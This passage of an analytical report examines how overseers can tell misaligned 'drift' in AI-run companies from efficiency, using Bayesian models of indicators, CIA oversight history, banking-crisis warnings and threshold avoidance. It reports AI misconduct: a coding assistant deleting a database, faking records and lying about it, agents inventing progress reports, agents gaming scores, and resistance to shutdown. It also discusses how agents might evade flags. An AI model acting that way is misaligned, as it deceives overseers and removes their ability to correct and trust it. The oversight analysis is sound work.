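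### Obedience and disobedience in the same agency

The CIA bypassed the officials who reviewed its covert operations at least twice. In 1970 President Nixon told CIA officials not to consult the reviewing body, the Forty Committee, about their efforts to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. In the plot that used gangsters against Castro, CIA officials themselves decided not to inform the reviewers. A reviewer who learned of either operation afterwards would have seen an agency evading its overseers, even though the CIA was following the president's orders in Chile.

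The CIA also kept poison that Nixon had ordered the government to destroy. He issued directives on biological weapons and toxins in November 1969 and February 1970. According to the CIA's account, the agency searched its laboratory storage in 1975 and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Staff familiar with the project had believed the material was gone, but nobody could find a record of its destruction.

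Helms recalled giving an oral order to destroy the toxin. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of it, said he had never received one. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the order should apparently have reached him through Sidney Gottlieb, the head of technical services. The written directive would have settled the matter, since a Defense Department witness told the Church Committee that it clearly covered shellfish toxin. But Helms had testified that it was too secret to show even to the CIA staff who worked on biological warfare.

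Time reported that William Colby, the director in 1975, thought people absorbed in the subject couldn't bear to see the toxin destroyed. It took 100 pounds of shellfish to make one gram, so the 11 grams had required more than half a ton. That motive suggests deliberate disobedience, but if the order never reached Gordon, he didn't disobey it. Helms may have misremembered giving it, Gottlieb may have failed to pass it on, or Gordon may have ignored it.

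The agency as a whole still departed from the president's order for five years. That is drift on a narrow matter, even if nobody disobeyed on purpose. An organization can follow nearly all its orders and disobey one, so overseers should check compliance with each important order instead of giving the organization a single verdict.

### Cases from Spain and Australia

Between 1983 and 1987, a group called GAL killed 27 people, mostly in southwestern France, in a campaign against the Basque separatist group ETA. A Spanish court convicted two police officers in 1991, while the government denied involvement. In 1998, Spain's Supreme Court convicted a former interior minister, José Barrionuevo, over a kidnapping in which the group seized the wrong man. The judges were divided, and Barrionuevo maintained his innocence. Someone who stopped following the case in 1991 might have concluded that the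 officers acted on their own.

In 2020, an Australian military inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton identified real insubordination. It reported credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, and found no evidence that commanders above the patrols had known. Some junior soldiers had shot prisoners on the orders of their patrol commanders, who were themselves breaking the army's rules. Soldiers had also placed weapons beside bodies to make the killings look lawful, so photographs that appeared to show compliance were evidence of violations.

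### Whose orders?

An overseer must know whose orders count before deciding whether an organization has drifted. Three other problems can produce the same flag, and each needs a different remedy.

**A hidden principal.** Suppose a supplier's consultant still has a login to the parts company's system and uses it to order the agents to buy from that supplier. The agents are obeying someone with no right to direct them, so the company has drifted from its owners' wishes and the flag is correct. The owners should cancel the login and check what else the consultant ordered. Training the agents to be more obedient could make things worse. If the secret instructions came from an owner with the authority to give them, the flag would be a false positive, but the other owners would still need to know about the instructions.

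**A conflict between principals.** The Pike Committee describes a $10 million program to influence an election in an allied country. The American ambassador told the CIA's local chief not to reveal his plans to Washington, but the chief reported them to headquarters anyway. Later, the national security adviser had the CIA draft its own plan without telling the ambassador or the State Department. Both times, the ambassador could have accused the agency of going behind his back, but the second time it was following White House instructions.

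The parts company would have the same problem if one owner demanded growth and the other two demanded dividends. Replacing the agents wouldn't help, because the new ones would receive the same contradictory orders. The owners need to agree which decisions require a majority and whose instruction prevails until they vote.

If all three owners told the agents to sell counterfeit brake pads, the order would be unlawful, but the company would not drift by following it. Reporting the sales to the owners would achieve nothing, since they already know. The agents should refuse, and someone outside the company, such as a regulator, needs a way to find out. The Church Committee proposed making it a crime to assassinate a foreign official, and the ban would have covered government officials acting under orders, according to *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*.

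Any of these problems can be as serious as drift. A customer whose counterfeit brakes fail is harmed just as much if the agents were following orders. Overseers who find that a drift flag was false should therefore record the problem they found instead and pass it to someone who can deal with it.

### Records that could prove obedience

An AI-run organization would need several kinds of record to prove that it had followed orders:

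| Record | What it helps to prove | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction in its exact words, with the time and the giver's digital signature | Who ordered what | Anyone with the giver's signing key, possibly including an agent |
| A dated list of who may direct the agents, on which subjects, and whose word prevails | That the giver had authority | An owner or administrator who edits the list later |
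| The agents' plain description of what they will do, with the giver's approval | That the giver knew what would follow | Agents that leave out important details |
| A link from each action to its instruction, made before the action | That the action had an order behind it | Agents that cite a vague order to justify almost anything |
| Cancellations, objections and expiry dates | That the order was still in force | Anyone who can delete entries |
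| Confirmation that the order reached the right agents and that they carried it out | That the organization complied | Agents that report work they haven't done |

(A digital signature is a code that can be produced only with a secret key.)

The plain description matters because a principal may approve something without understanding it. In 1961, the CIA asked Adolf Berle, a State Department official, for permission to pass machine guns to opponents of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. Berle learned only through "cross-examination" that the opponents planned to assassinate Trujillo, according to his memorandum in the Church Committee's report. The parts company's agents should therefore write "buy most of the remaining alternators and raise the price", not "strengthen our market position".

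The owners also need to know whether anyone has changed the records. The company could compute a hash of each entry, a short code that depends on the entry's exact contents, and include it in the next entry. It could send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. If someone later altered or deleted an entry, the recalculated hashes would not match the auditor's copies. Matching hashes would not prove that an entry was true when it was written, or that every instruction had been entered.

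An owner could still give an order by phone and later deny it. The owners could forbid the agents to act on unrecorded instructions for large or unusual decisions. Carrying out such a decision without a recorded order would then break the rule, whoever had asked for it. Confidential orders could be recorded too, because the auditor could hold an encrypted copy and confirm its date without reading it.

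Such a rule may be easier to apply to AI agents than to intelligence officers, because most instructions reach agents through software that can log them. But owners can also influence agents by changing their settings or replacing the model, so the company should record those changes too. An agent's memory of an order is poor evidence, since it can contain fabrications, as happened at HurumoAI.

The hardest person to guard against is someone who controls both the agents and the log, such as an owner with administrator access or an employee of the software supplier. That person could give an order and keep it out of the log. The other owners might discover the order only by comparing the log with bank statements and finding a payment that no recorded instruction explains.

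## Which combinations of signs tell drift from efficiency

Even with complete records of who ordered what, the parts company's owners would still have to explain four signs: fast growth, heavy reinvestment, decisions they can't reconstruct and few vetoes. None of these alone is strong evidence of drift. The owners may hope that all four together show whether the company has drifted.

### The tempting calculation

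Suppose that each sign has the invented rates of the earlier growth indicator, so that it appears in 80% of drifted organizations and 10% of loyal ones. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 8. With a base rate of 1%, the odds of drift start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by all four ratios gives:

1/99 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096/99

The odds are about 41 to 1 in favour of drift, or a probability of 97.6%. Owners who believed this figure might well shut the agents down.

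The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. Among loyal companies, knowing that a company grows fast must not make it any more likely that it reinvests heavily or that its owners veto little. The same must hold among drifted companies. (The signs can still be correlated across all companies taken together, because drift would cause all of them.)

If each of the four signs appeared independently in 10% of loyal companies, only 1 in 10,000 loyal companies would show all four. But the signs are probably not independent, because a loyal company whose agents are very good at their work tends to grow, find profitable uses for its cash, make decisions too intricate for its owners to trace, and give them little to veto.

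### Efficiency as a common cause

A slightly more realistic model divides loyal organizations into two kinds. Suppose that 10% of them are highly efficient and show each sign with a probability of 0.9, while the other 90% are ordinary and show it with a probability of 0.011. The share of loyal organizations with any given sign is then:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.0999

This is still 10%, so each sign alone still has a likelihood ratio of 8. An overseer who tested the indicators one at a time would notice nothing different. But if the signs are independent within each kind, the share of loyal organizations with all four is:

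0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.011⁴ = 0.0656

So 6.6% of loyal organizations show all four signs, about 650 times the share given by the tempting calculation. Nearly all of the organizations in that 6.6% are efficient.

The probability of drift when all four signs appear also depends on how often they occur together in drifted organizations. If the signs are independent in those organizations, 0.8⁴, or 41%, of them show all four. The likelihood ratio is then 0.41/0.0656, or 6.2, and the odds of drift are 6.2 to 99, a probability of about 6%. If the signs always occur together in drifted organizations, 80% show all four, the ratio is 12.2, and the probability is about 11%.

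The same result in a population of 100,000 organizations looks like this:

| Group | Organizations | Showing all four signs |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 1,000 | 410 if the signs are independent, 800 if they always occur together |
| Loyal and highly efficient | 9,900 | 6,495 |
| Loyal and ordinary | 89,100 | Almost none |

Nobody knows how often all four signs occur together in drifted organizations. Each sign is missing from 20% of them, so between 20% and 80% show all four. With the share of loyal organizations that show all four fixed at 6.6%, the probability that an organization with all four signs has drifted is between 3% and 11%.

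Finding more of the signs hardly changes the probability in this model. The table assumes that the signs are independent among drifted organizations and that the owners haven't yet checked the remaining ones:

| Signs found so far | Probability of drift if the signs are independent among loyal organizations | Probability if efficiency is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.4% |
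| 3 | 84% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 97.6% | 5.9% |

One sign is enough to show that the company is probably not an ordinary loyal one. After that, the owners are mostly choosing between drift and efficiency, which both explain the remaining signs well. The last column falls slightly only because the invented rates make each sign a little more common in efficient companies (90%) than in drifted ones (80%). If both rates were 90%, the later signs would leave the probability almost unchanged.

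A missing sign can be more informative than an extra one. Suppose the owners check all four signs and find exactly two. Few efficient companies lack two of the signs, so in this model the probability of drift is 22%, much higher than if the owners had found all four. But if the signs always occurred together in drifted companies, finding exactly two would rule drift out. The meaning of this result therefore depends on how often the signs occur together in drifted companies, which nobody has tested.

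The results also depend on how common very efficient companies are. If they made up 1% of loyal organizations instead of 10%, and each sign alone still had a false-positive rate of 10%, seeing all four signs would raise the probability of drift to 38%, which is serious but still far below 97.6%.

Overseers can avoid some of this guesswork by counting how often the signs occur together in companies that auditors have judged loyal. Among 200 such companies, almost certainly none will show all four signs if the signs are independent, while the common-cause model predicts about 13. If 13 do, the 95% interval for the true share is about 4% to 11%. With a joint sensitivity of 41%, the probability that a company showing all four signs has drifted is then between about 4% and 10%. The owners of a single company can't do this count, but a regulator or the developer that supplies the agents could.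 The sample must include fast-growing loyal companies, or it will underestimate the joint rate.

### Adding a sign that efficiency does not produce

Once a company shows all four signs, the owners learn little from a fifth that efficiency would also produce. They need a sign that is common in drifted companies and rare in efficient, loyal ones.

An independent stock count could be such a sign. An outsider counts the parts in the warehouse and compares the result with the agents' reports. Suppose the count contradicts the reports at 50% of drifted companies and 1% of loyal ones, efficient or not. Of the 410 drifted companies with all four signs, 205 would fail the count, compared with about 65 of the 6,495 efficient ones. A company that has all four signs and fails the count would then have a 76% probability of having drifted (205 in 270).

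If the count agrees with the reports, the remaining 205 drifted companies are mixed with about 6,430 loyal ones, and the probability of drift falls from 6% to 3%. It doesn't fall further because half the drifted companies would also pass this check. For example, agents that had come to value a large inventory might report every alternator accurately.

The failed count has a likelihood ratio of 50, while the four original signs together have a ratio of 6.2. A failed count alone would raise the probability of drift from 1% to 34%.

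The 76% probability of drift after a failed stock count depends heavily on the 1% failure rate for efficient loyal companies. Efficiency may not cause false stock reports, but incompetence can. Suppose 5% of the efficient companies keep poor records, and half of those would fail the count. About 3.5% of efficient loyal companies then fail, and the probability of drift after a failed count drops to 48%. Agents that invent progress reports, as HurumoAI's did, could also cause failures.

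A second count of the same warehouse would add little, because poor records would produce the same mismatch again. The owners would learn more from the direction of the errors. Careless records should overstate some items and understate others. If every error overstates the stock, carelessness is less likely, although theft by a supplier or an employee could still explain the pattern.

A stock count also tests only the efficiency explanation. If one owner had secretly told the agents to put expansion above all else, the count would match the reports and the other two owners would not learn about the instruction. They would learn more by asking that owner and checking the instruction log. The best sign to check next is therefore one that would be surprising if the currently most likely innocent explanation were true.

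### Counting indicators and the Level 4 warning

Counting signs is simpler than modeling their causes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale that runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses counts in its upper levels. Level 3 includes cases where two or more indicators occur in the same system or context. Level 4, called "severe", includes "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case". It also lists widespread production incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but the wording doesn't make clear whether one of these is enough.

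Their seven indicators include deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources, which efficiency doesn't normally produce, so the rule is less prone to the problem above than a count of growth, reinvestment, opacity and vetoes would be. But the indicators overlap, so one act can count several times.

One case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify is an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. They classify this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming, which they define to include misrepresentation, concealment of errors and fabricated justifications, respectively. A single cover-up can meet all three definitions, and so reach the count for Level 4 without any independent evidence of a lasting change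 in what the system pursues.

Suppose a cover-up of this kind occurs in 40% of drifted organizations and 5% of loyal ones, and always triggers all three indicators. Together, the indicators have a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability of drift from 1% to 7.5%. An overseer who treated them as independent and multiplied three ratios of 8 would get 84%.

Counting also becomes less reliable as the list of signs grows. Pollanen shows that a system with a fixed threshold fails at about the point where the average innocent person matches as many attributes as the threshold requires. For example, suppose that each sign on a list appears independently in 10% of loyal organizations, and that any three raise a warning:

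| Signs on the list | Loyal organizations that show three or more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 2.6% |
| 14 | 16% |
| 30 | 59% |

An overseer who adds signs to be thorough should therefore raise the threshold too.

Repeated readings of one sign cause a similar problem. In Pollanen's approximation, k consecutive readings count as only about k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ is the time over which readings stay correlated. If one popular product keeps the parts company's sales high for about 13 weeks at a time, 52 weekly growth flags count as about two independent readings.

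The Institute for Security and Technology doesn't seem to apply its own count of indicators mechanically. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assessed the incidents that OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had reported in the summer of 2026. It found that five indicators converged, yet assigned Level 2. The five came from several separate incidents, which may be why the Level 4 rule for a single case did not apply. But this leaves an outsider unsure when several indicators amount to one case.

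The scale is also meant to show how severe a situation is, and a count of indicators may be more useful for that than as evidence of drift. A documented case where an agent lied, took resources and manipulated an employee is probably more serious than one where it only lied, even if all three acts had the same cause. The count becomes a problem when someone treats "three indicators" as three separate reasons to believe that an organization has drifted.

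For that purpose, a plain count is exactly right when the signs are independent within each group, have the same likelihood ratio and come from a list fixed in advance. Each additional sign then multiplies the odds by the same amount. Small departures from these conditions do little harm, but large ones are harmful because counting signs gives equal weight to a failed stock count, with a ratio of 50, and general opacity, which had a ratio of 1.4 in the earlier example.

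### How economists chose warning signs of banking crises

Economists face a similar problem when they try to predict banking crises, except that they have real crises to learn from. Credit and asset prices tend to rise unusually fast before a crisis, but they can also rise fast because an economy's prospects have improved.

Much of this research builds on work that Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart published in 1999. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, describes how their system monitors several indicators that tend to behave unusually before a crisis, each with its own threshold. They judged indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio:

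noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm periods with a false signal / share of crises correctly signalled

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity, which makes it the inverse of the likelihood ratio. An indicator that signals before 60% of crises and in 30% of calm periods has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 2.

Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, looked for combinations. Their data covered 34 countries and 40 crises from 1960 to 1999. For each year, they measured how far credit (as a share of GDP), share prices and the exchange rate stood above their trends, using only data up to that year. A combined indicator gave a signal only when all its parts exceeded their thresholds in the same year, and they chose those thresholds jointly. A signal was correct if a crisis began within three years:

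| Combination | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and share prices | 60% | 0.06 | About 17 |
| Credit and exchange rate | 43% | 0.08 | About 12 |
| Credit and either of the other two | 70% | 0.08 | About 12 |
| All three | 33% | 0.03 | About 33 |

(The share-price figure is from two years earlier, because share prices tended to peak well before a crisis. The exchange-rate threshold differs between combinations.)

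Borio and Lowe counted how often the whole combination of signs appeared before crises and in calm periods, instead of multiplying the ratios of separate signs. If an improving economy pushed up credit and share prices together without a crisis, the 0.06 already includes that false signal. Counting how many loyal companies show all four signs is the same remedy.

Requiring all three signs roughly doubled the likelihood ratio compared with requiring only credit and share prices, but it raised the share of missed crises from 40% to two thirds. Borio and Lowe thought that missing a crisis was worse than raising a false alarm, so they generally gave more weight to the share of crises predicted. They considered requiring all three signs more useful for authorities that want strong evidence before they act.

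Even the good combinations produced many false alarms. In industrial countries, credit and share prices together predicted 63% of crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.04, which is a likelihood ratio of 25. Yet about 60% of their signals were false, because crises are rare. The industrial countries in the sample had 16 crises in 40 years, or about one per country every 50 years. Requiring all three signs reduced the share of false signals to below 40%.

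Some of the misses came from the way Borio and Lowe combined the signs. In South Korea in the late 1990s, the credit and exchange-rate signals came one year apart, so the combination never gave a warning. In Britain in the early 1970s, credit alone would have given a warning, but share prices were too low for the pair to give one. An overseer who required all signs of drift to appear in the same quarter could likewise miss a company whose decisions became opaque a year before its vetoes fell.

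In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, a 2009 article that revisits the earlier one, Borio and Drehmann set thresholds for the indicators using data from 18 industrial countries for 1980 to 2003, then tested them on data from 2004 to 2008. The combination of credit and share prices had predicted 77% of the 13 crises in the earlier period, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.06, but it gave no warning of the crisis that peaked in 2008.

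This is probably because share prices had been a proxy for property prices. In earlier booms, share prices typically peaked about two years before property prices, so high share prices also indicated a property boom after a suitable delay. This time share prices peaked in the early 2000s and property prices in about 2006 or later. Borio and Lowe had written in 2002 that property prices probably mattered more, but lacked the data to use them.

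Borio and Drehmann also tested a version that signaled when credit was high together with either property or share prices. At its lowest thresholds, it predicted four of seven crises under a narrow definition of crisis and seven of fourteen under a broad one. The noise-to-signal ratios were 0.62 and 0.67, so the likelihood ratios were only about 1.5. At its highest thresholds, it predicted only the US crisis.

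These later ratios may make the indicator look worse than it was. The test covered only five years and few calm periods, and some signals counted as false because they came more than three years before a crisis. The indicator missed Germany and the Netherlands because their banks lost money on foreign investments while credit and prices at home looked normal.

Signs of drift could lose their value in the same way. Suppose that in one generation of AI models, agents that hide things also write unusually long explanations. Overseers might then treat long explanations as a sign of concealment, but this sign would stop working if the next generation wrote concisely whether or not it was hiding anything. Overseers could notice this sooner if they recorded why each sign belongs in the combination and checked that the reason still held whenever the company changed models.

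Thresholds chosen to minimize the noise-to-signal ratio can miss most crises. When Borio and Drehmann chose them this way, one version had virtually no false signals but predicted only one of 13 crises (8%). They preferred to minimize the ratio only among thresholds that predicted at least two thirds of crises. With so few crises, each one changed the share predicted by almost eight percentage points, so they advised policymakers to look at ranges of thresholds instead of exact values.

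Overseers of AI-run organizations have no confirmed cases of drift to test a minimum combination of signs against. A combination that never appears in loyal companies may also never appear in drifted ones.

### Useful pairs of signs

The pairs below combine signs and tests from earlier sections. A good pair includes something that the most obvious innocent cause would not produce. Fast growth and heavy reinvestment make a poor pair, since efficiency explains both.

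Nobody has measured how well any of these pairs identifies drift in AI-run organizations. "Partly measured" means that researchers have tested a related link elsewhere, and "reasoned" means that the pair rests on argument alone. None of the pairs completely rules out the innocent cause listed in the second column.

| Pair of signs | Innocent cause it makes unlikely | Innocent cause it leaves | Basis |
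|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth and heavy reinvestment | A popular product that sells without new investment | High efficiency, or an order to expand | Reasoned |
| Heavy reinvestment and a low return on the newest capital | Skilled investment that pays quickly | Projects that take years to pay, or incompetence | Partly measured: companies that sharply raised investment later had lower stock returns |
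| Fast growth and a stock count that contradicts the reports | High efficiency | Poor records, or agents that invent reports | Reasoned, with invented rates |
| Few vetoes and few planted proposals caught | Better proposals as the whole explanation | Busy owners of a loyal company | Partly measured: paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Opacity on embarrassing matters and a clear gain from hiding them | Complexity spread evenly across the business | Missed targets that are also hard to explain | Partly measured: hard-to-read reports went with short-lived profits more strongly where managers held many stock options |
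| Excellent results and sales too large for the market | Exceptional skill | Customers missing from the market estimate | One case: Madoff's claimed trades were too large for the options market |
| A baffling purchase and more buying after a clear order to stop | A clever plan, or conflicting instructions | A secret order from another owner | Partly measured: giving shutdown clear priority ended one model's resistance to it |
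| A payment outside the agents' authority and no recorded instruction for it | A confidential plan that the owners approved and logged | An order by phone that nobody recorded | Reasoned |

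## How honest organizations change their conduct to avoid being flagged

The calculations so far assume that companies behave the same way whether or not they know which signs overseers watch. But a flag can bring an inspection, lost customers or a shutdown, so even a loyal company may change its conduct, at some expense, to avoid one.

Suppose a regulator inspects every AI-run company whose revenue grows by more than 50% in a year, and an inspection costs the company $300,000 in accountants' fees and delayed orders. The parts company has revenue of $40 million and could grow by 55% next year. To stop at 50%, its agents would have to turn away $2 million of orders. The company earns about 10 cents of cash on each dollar of sales, so this would cost the owners $200,000 a year, which is less than the inspection. Agents that look after the owners' money would therefore hold growth at 50%. If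 the company could double its revenue, staying under the limit would cost $2 million, and the agents would accept the inspection.

The owners lose $200,000 in cash, and the regulator can no longer tell a company that naturally grew by 50% from one that held its growth to 50%.

### Earnings targets

Human managers make similar trade-offs. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and asked how much value their companies would give up to avoid uneven earnings. Of the 302 who answered for public companies, 78% said their company would give up some value (52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount).

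Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company with a 12% cost of capital. On average, the executives gave their company an 80% chance of accepting the project if earnings would still match analysts' forecasts, and a 59% chance if accepting it meant missing the forecast by 10 cents a share.

One reason was fear of suspicion. About 60% agreed that missing a target might make outsiders think the company had previously unknown problems. One finance chief compared a missed target to a cockroach, because people who see one assume there are "hundreds behind the walls".

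To reach a target, 80% of the executives surveyed would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. An overseer who audits the books may therefore find nothing wrong at a company that has given up good projects to look normal.

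The response rate was only 10.4%, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. The executives might also have understated conduct that reflects badly on them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, concluded that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than then-recent high-profile frauds did. That comparison is hard to check because a project a company never starts doesn't appear as a loss in its accounts.

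Almost all the executives (97%) preferred smooth earnings. Smoothness helped distinguish Madoff's fund from Medallion, but it is weaker evidence of fraud among companies if honest managers also work to produce it.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50 in tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

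Firms just below the threshold were also more productive than their size would suggest, probably because some of them would otherwise have grown past it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of innovating firms fell sharply just below the threshold. A limit on growth could similarly hold back the efficient, loyal companies that overseers would least want to restrain.

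Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP with France's partly rigid wages, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These totals include unemployment and the effect on larger firms, so they overstate the cost of avoidance alone.

Some of the apparent avoidance may be false reporting. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which employers can't easily manipulate, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms could gain from under-reporting because unions and employees often see only the declared number. The share of firms with a works council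 jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues also found a less distinct break in the payroll data, but their cost estimates from the two sources were similar. They rely mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 employees, rather than on the spike. The dispute matters to a regulator who sees many AI-run companies with growth just under 50%, because those companies may have turned away orders or moved December's invoices to January. Delivery records would help the regulator tell which they did.

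### Banks that report too much

A company can also avoid trouble by reporting too much to its overseers. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, who can fine them for failing to report money laundering. In the model in Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so the authorities can end up with less information even though they receive more reports.

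Suppose a report costs a bank $50, and the bank expects a $1 million fine for each laundering transaction it fails to report. On average, it then saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being laundering. But if investigators only have time for 100 reports a month, the extra reports may lead them to find fewer cases. If the bank sends 50 strong reports, half of them correct, they find 25 cases. If it adds 950 weak reports that contain another 10 cases, and the investigators choose 100 of the 1,000 at random, they find three or four on average.

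Financial institutions in the United States filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. About 10% of the criminal investigations that the tax authority opened began with one of these reports. These figures don't show how many of the reports were useful, because the 10% is a share of investigations, not of reports.

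FinCEN's table for five FBI programs lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on people under investigation, equal to 0.4% of the year's filings. The share of all reports used is probably higher because other agencies use them too, but FinCEN doesn't give an overall figure. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of currency transaction reports from 2014 to 2023. But banks file those for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anything, so the low figure isn't evidence that banks are too cautious.

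The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting law, argues that the reports have become less valuable each year for four years. But a report that doesn't start an investigation can still help with one. Investigators can also search the database for a name, which makes the useful reports easier to find than in the example above.

More pressure on banks doesn't always make their reports worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

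### Avoidance by AI agents

Loyal agents at the parts company could change their conduct to avoid triggering each indicator. They could hold growth below the limit, as in the first example. If overseers flagged decisions that nobody could understand, the agents might replace a complicated delivery schedule with a fixed weekly timetable that costs $30,000 more a year in freight. The owners could check the simpler schedule more easily, but they might not have chosen to pay that much for it.

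The agents could also submit bad proposals so that the owners have something to veto. The owners now veto 20 of 2,000 proposals a month, or 1%. If a rate below 5% raised a flag, the agents could avoid it by adding about 85 bad proposals a month, provided the owners vetoed them all. Reading these at five minutes each would take the owners about seven hours a month and give them no more control over the company than before.

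If the owners punished agents only for failing to report a problem, the agents might report every purchase. The owners would then probably read the reports less carefully, much as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

All four responses are inferences from human behaviour and from the agents' incentives. In two documented cases of related behaviour in AI systems, HurumoAI's agents invented progress reports, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for another way to get a passing score. Neither case shows loyal agents trying to spare their owners an inspection.

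### Effects on the likelihood ratio

Avoidance changes the value of a flag according to who avoids it. Take the earlier growth indicator, with a sensitivity of 80%, a false-positive rate of 10% and a base rate of drift of 1%. Suppose that three quarters of the companies it would have flagged in a given group now avoid the flag:

| Who avoids the flag | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of drift after a flag | Probability of drift without a flag |
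|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 10% | 8 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Loyal companies only | 80% | 2.5% | 32 | 24% | 0.2% |
| Drifted companies only | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2% | 0.9% |
| Both | 20% | 2.5% | 8 | 7.5% | 0.8% |

A flag becomes stronger evidence of drift when only loyal companies avoid it, though this comes at their owners' expense. If only drifted companies avoid it, the indicator becomes nearly useless. The likelihood ratio would be one if seven eighths of them avoided the flag, and if even more did, a flag would be evidence of loyalty.

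When both groups avoid the flag equally, its likelihood ratio and precision don't change. An overseer who tracked only the share of correct flags would notice nothing wrong, even though the indicator now catches 2 in 10 drifted companies instead of 8. In general:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of drifted companies that don't avoid the flag / share of loyal companies that don't)

Both shares refer to companies that the indicator would otherwise have flagged.

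It isn't clear whether honest or drifted companies would do more to avoid flags. Agents that knowingly pursue their own goals have more to lose from an inspection, since it could end their control of the company. But drift can also build up without any agent noticing, and a company where this happens has no special reason to hide. Overseers who measured an indicator's error rates before companies knew about it should therefore measure them again afterwards.

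### Secret limits, random audits and penalties

The regulator could keep the growth limit secret. Suppose the parts company knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. Each percentage point of growth it gives up costs $40,000 and lowers the risk of a $300,000 inspection by five percentage points, which saves an average of $15,000. Holding back no longer pays, so the company grows by 55%, as it would have without the limit. Its owners are no better off, because they face a 75% chance of an inspection, but the regulator now sees a growth figure that the company hasn't lowered to avoid being flagged.

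A secret limit does more harm than a published one when flags are very costly. If an inspection cost $1 million, each percentage point of growth the company gave up would save an expected $50,000, so the company would cut its growth all the way to 40%. That would cost the owners $600,000, compared with $200,000 under a published limit of 50%.

A secret limit may not stay secret. Companies learn something about it each time one of them is flagged, and agents that serve many companies could pool what they learn. A published limit lets the regulator look for avoidance. If it expects 60 companies to report growth between 45% and 50% but finds 110, about 50 have probably held back or changed their figures.

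The strongest objection to secret limits is that people should be able to know the rules in advance. A company can't comply with a limit it doesn't know, and a regulator could move the limit to catch a company it dislikes. This objection is decisive if crossing the limit is itself an offence or creates a duty, as the French threshold does. It is weaker if a flag only leads someone to look more closely.

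A reasonable compromise is for the regulator to publish the indicators, the forbidden conduct and the consequences of a flag, but not the exact limit. To prove later that it hadn't moved the limit, it could publish a hash of the limit combined with a long random text, then reveal the limit and the text at the end of the year. Without the random text, anyone could find the limit by hashing every likely number.

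Random audits don't require secrecy, because companies can know the odds without knowing who will be chosen, but they do little to discourage avoidance. If the regulator also inspected 10% of unflagged companies, staying under the limit would still save the parts company an expected $270,000, more than the $200,000 it costs. The regulator would have to inspect more than a third of unflagged companies to remove the incentive. Random audits are more useful for finding drifted companies that avoid flags and for updating the error rates, but they find few cases when drift is rare. At a base rate of 1%, 50 perfect audits would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one drifted company.

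Penalties work best against false figures and deliberately bad proposals, because records can expose them. French employers face heavy fines for errors in their payroll filings but no tax penalty for misstating their workforce in tax returns, where the spike at 49 employees appears. It would be much harder to prove that a company turned away orders to avoid a flag, and a regulator that treated 49% growth as suspicious would only create a new limit to avoid. A smaller penalty may reduce excessive reporting. If the bank in the earlier example expected a fine of $100,000 instead of $1 million, it would report only transactions with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being laundering.

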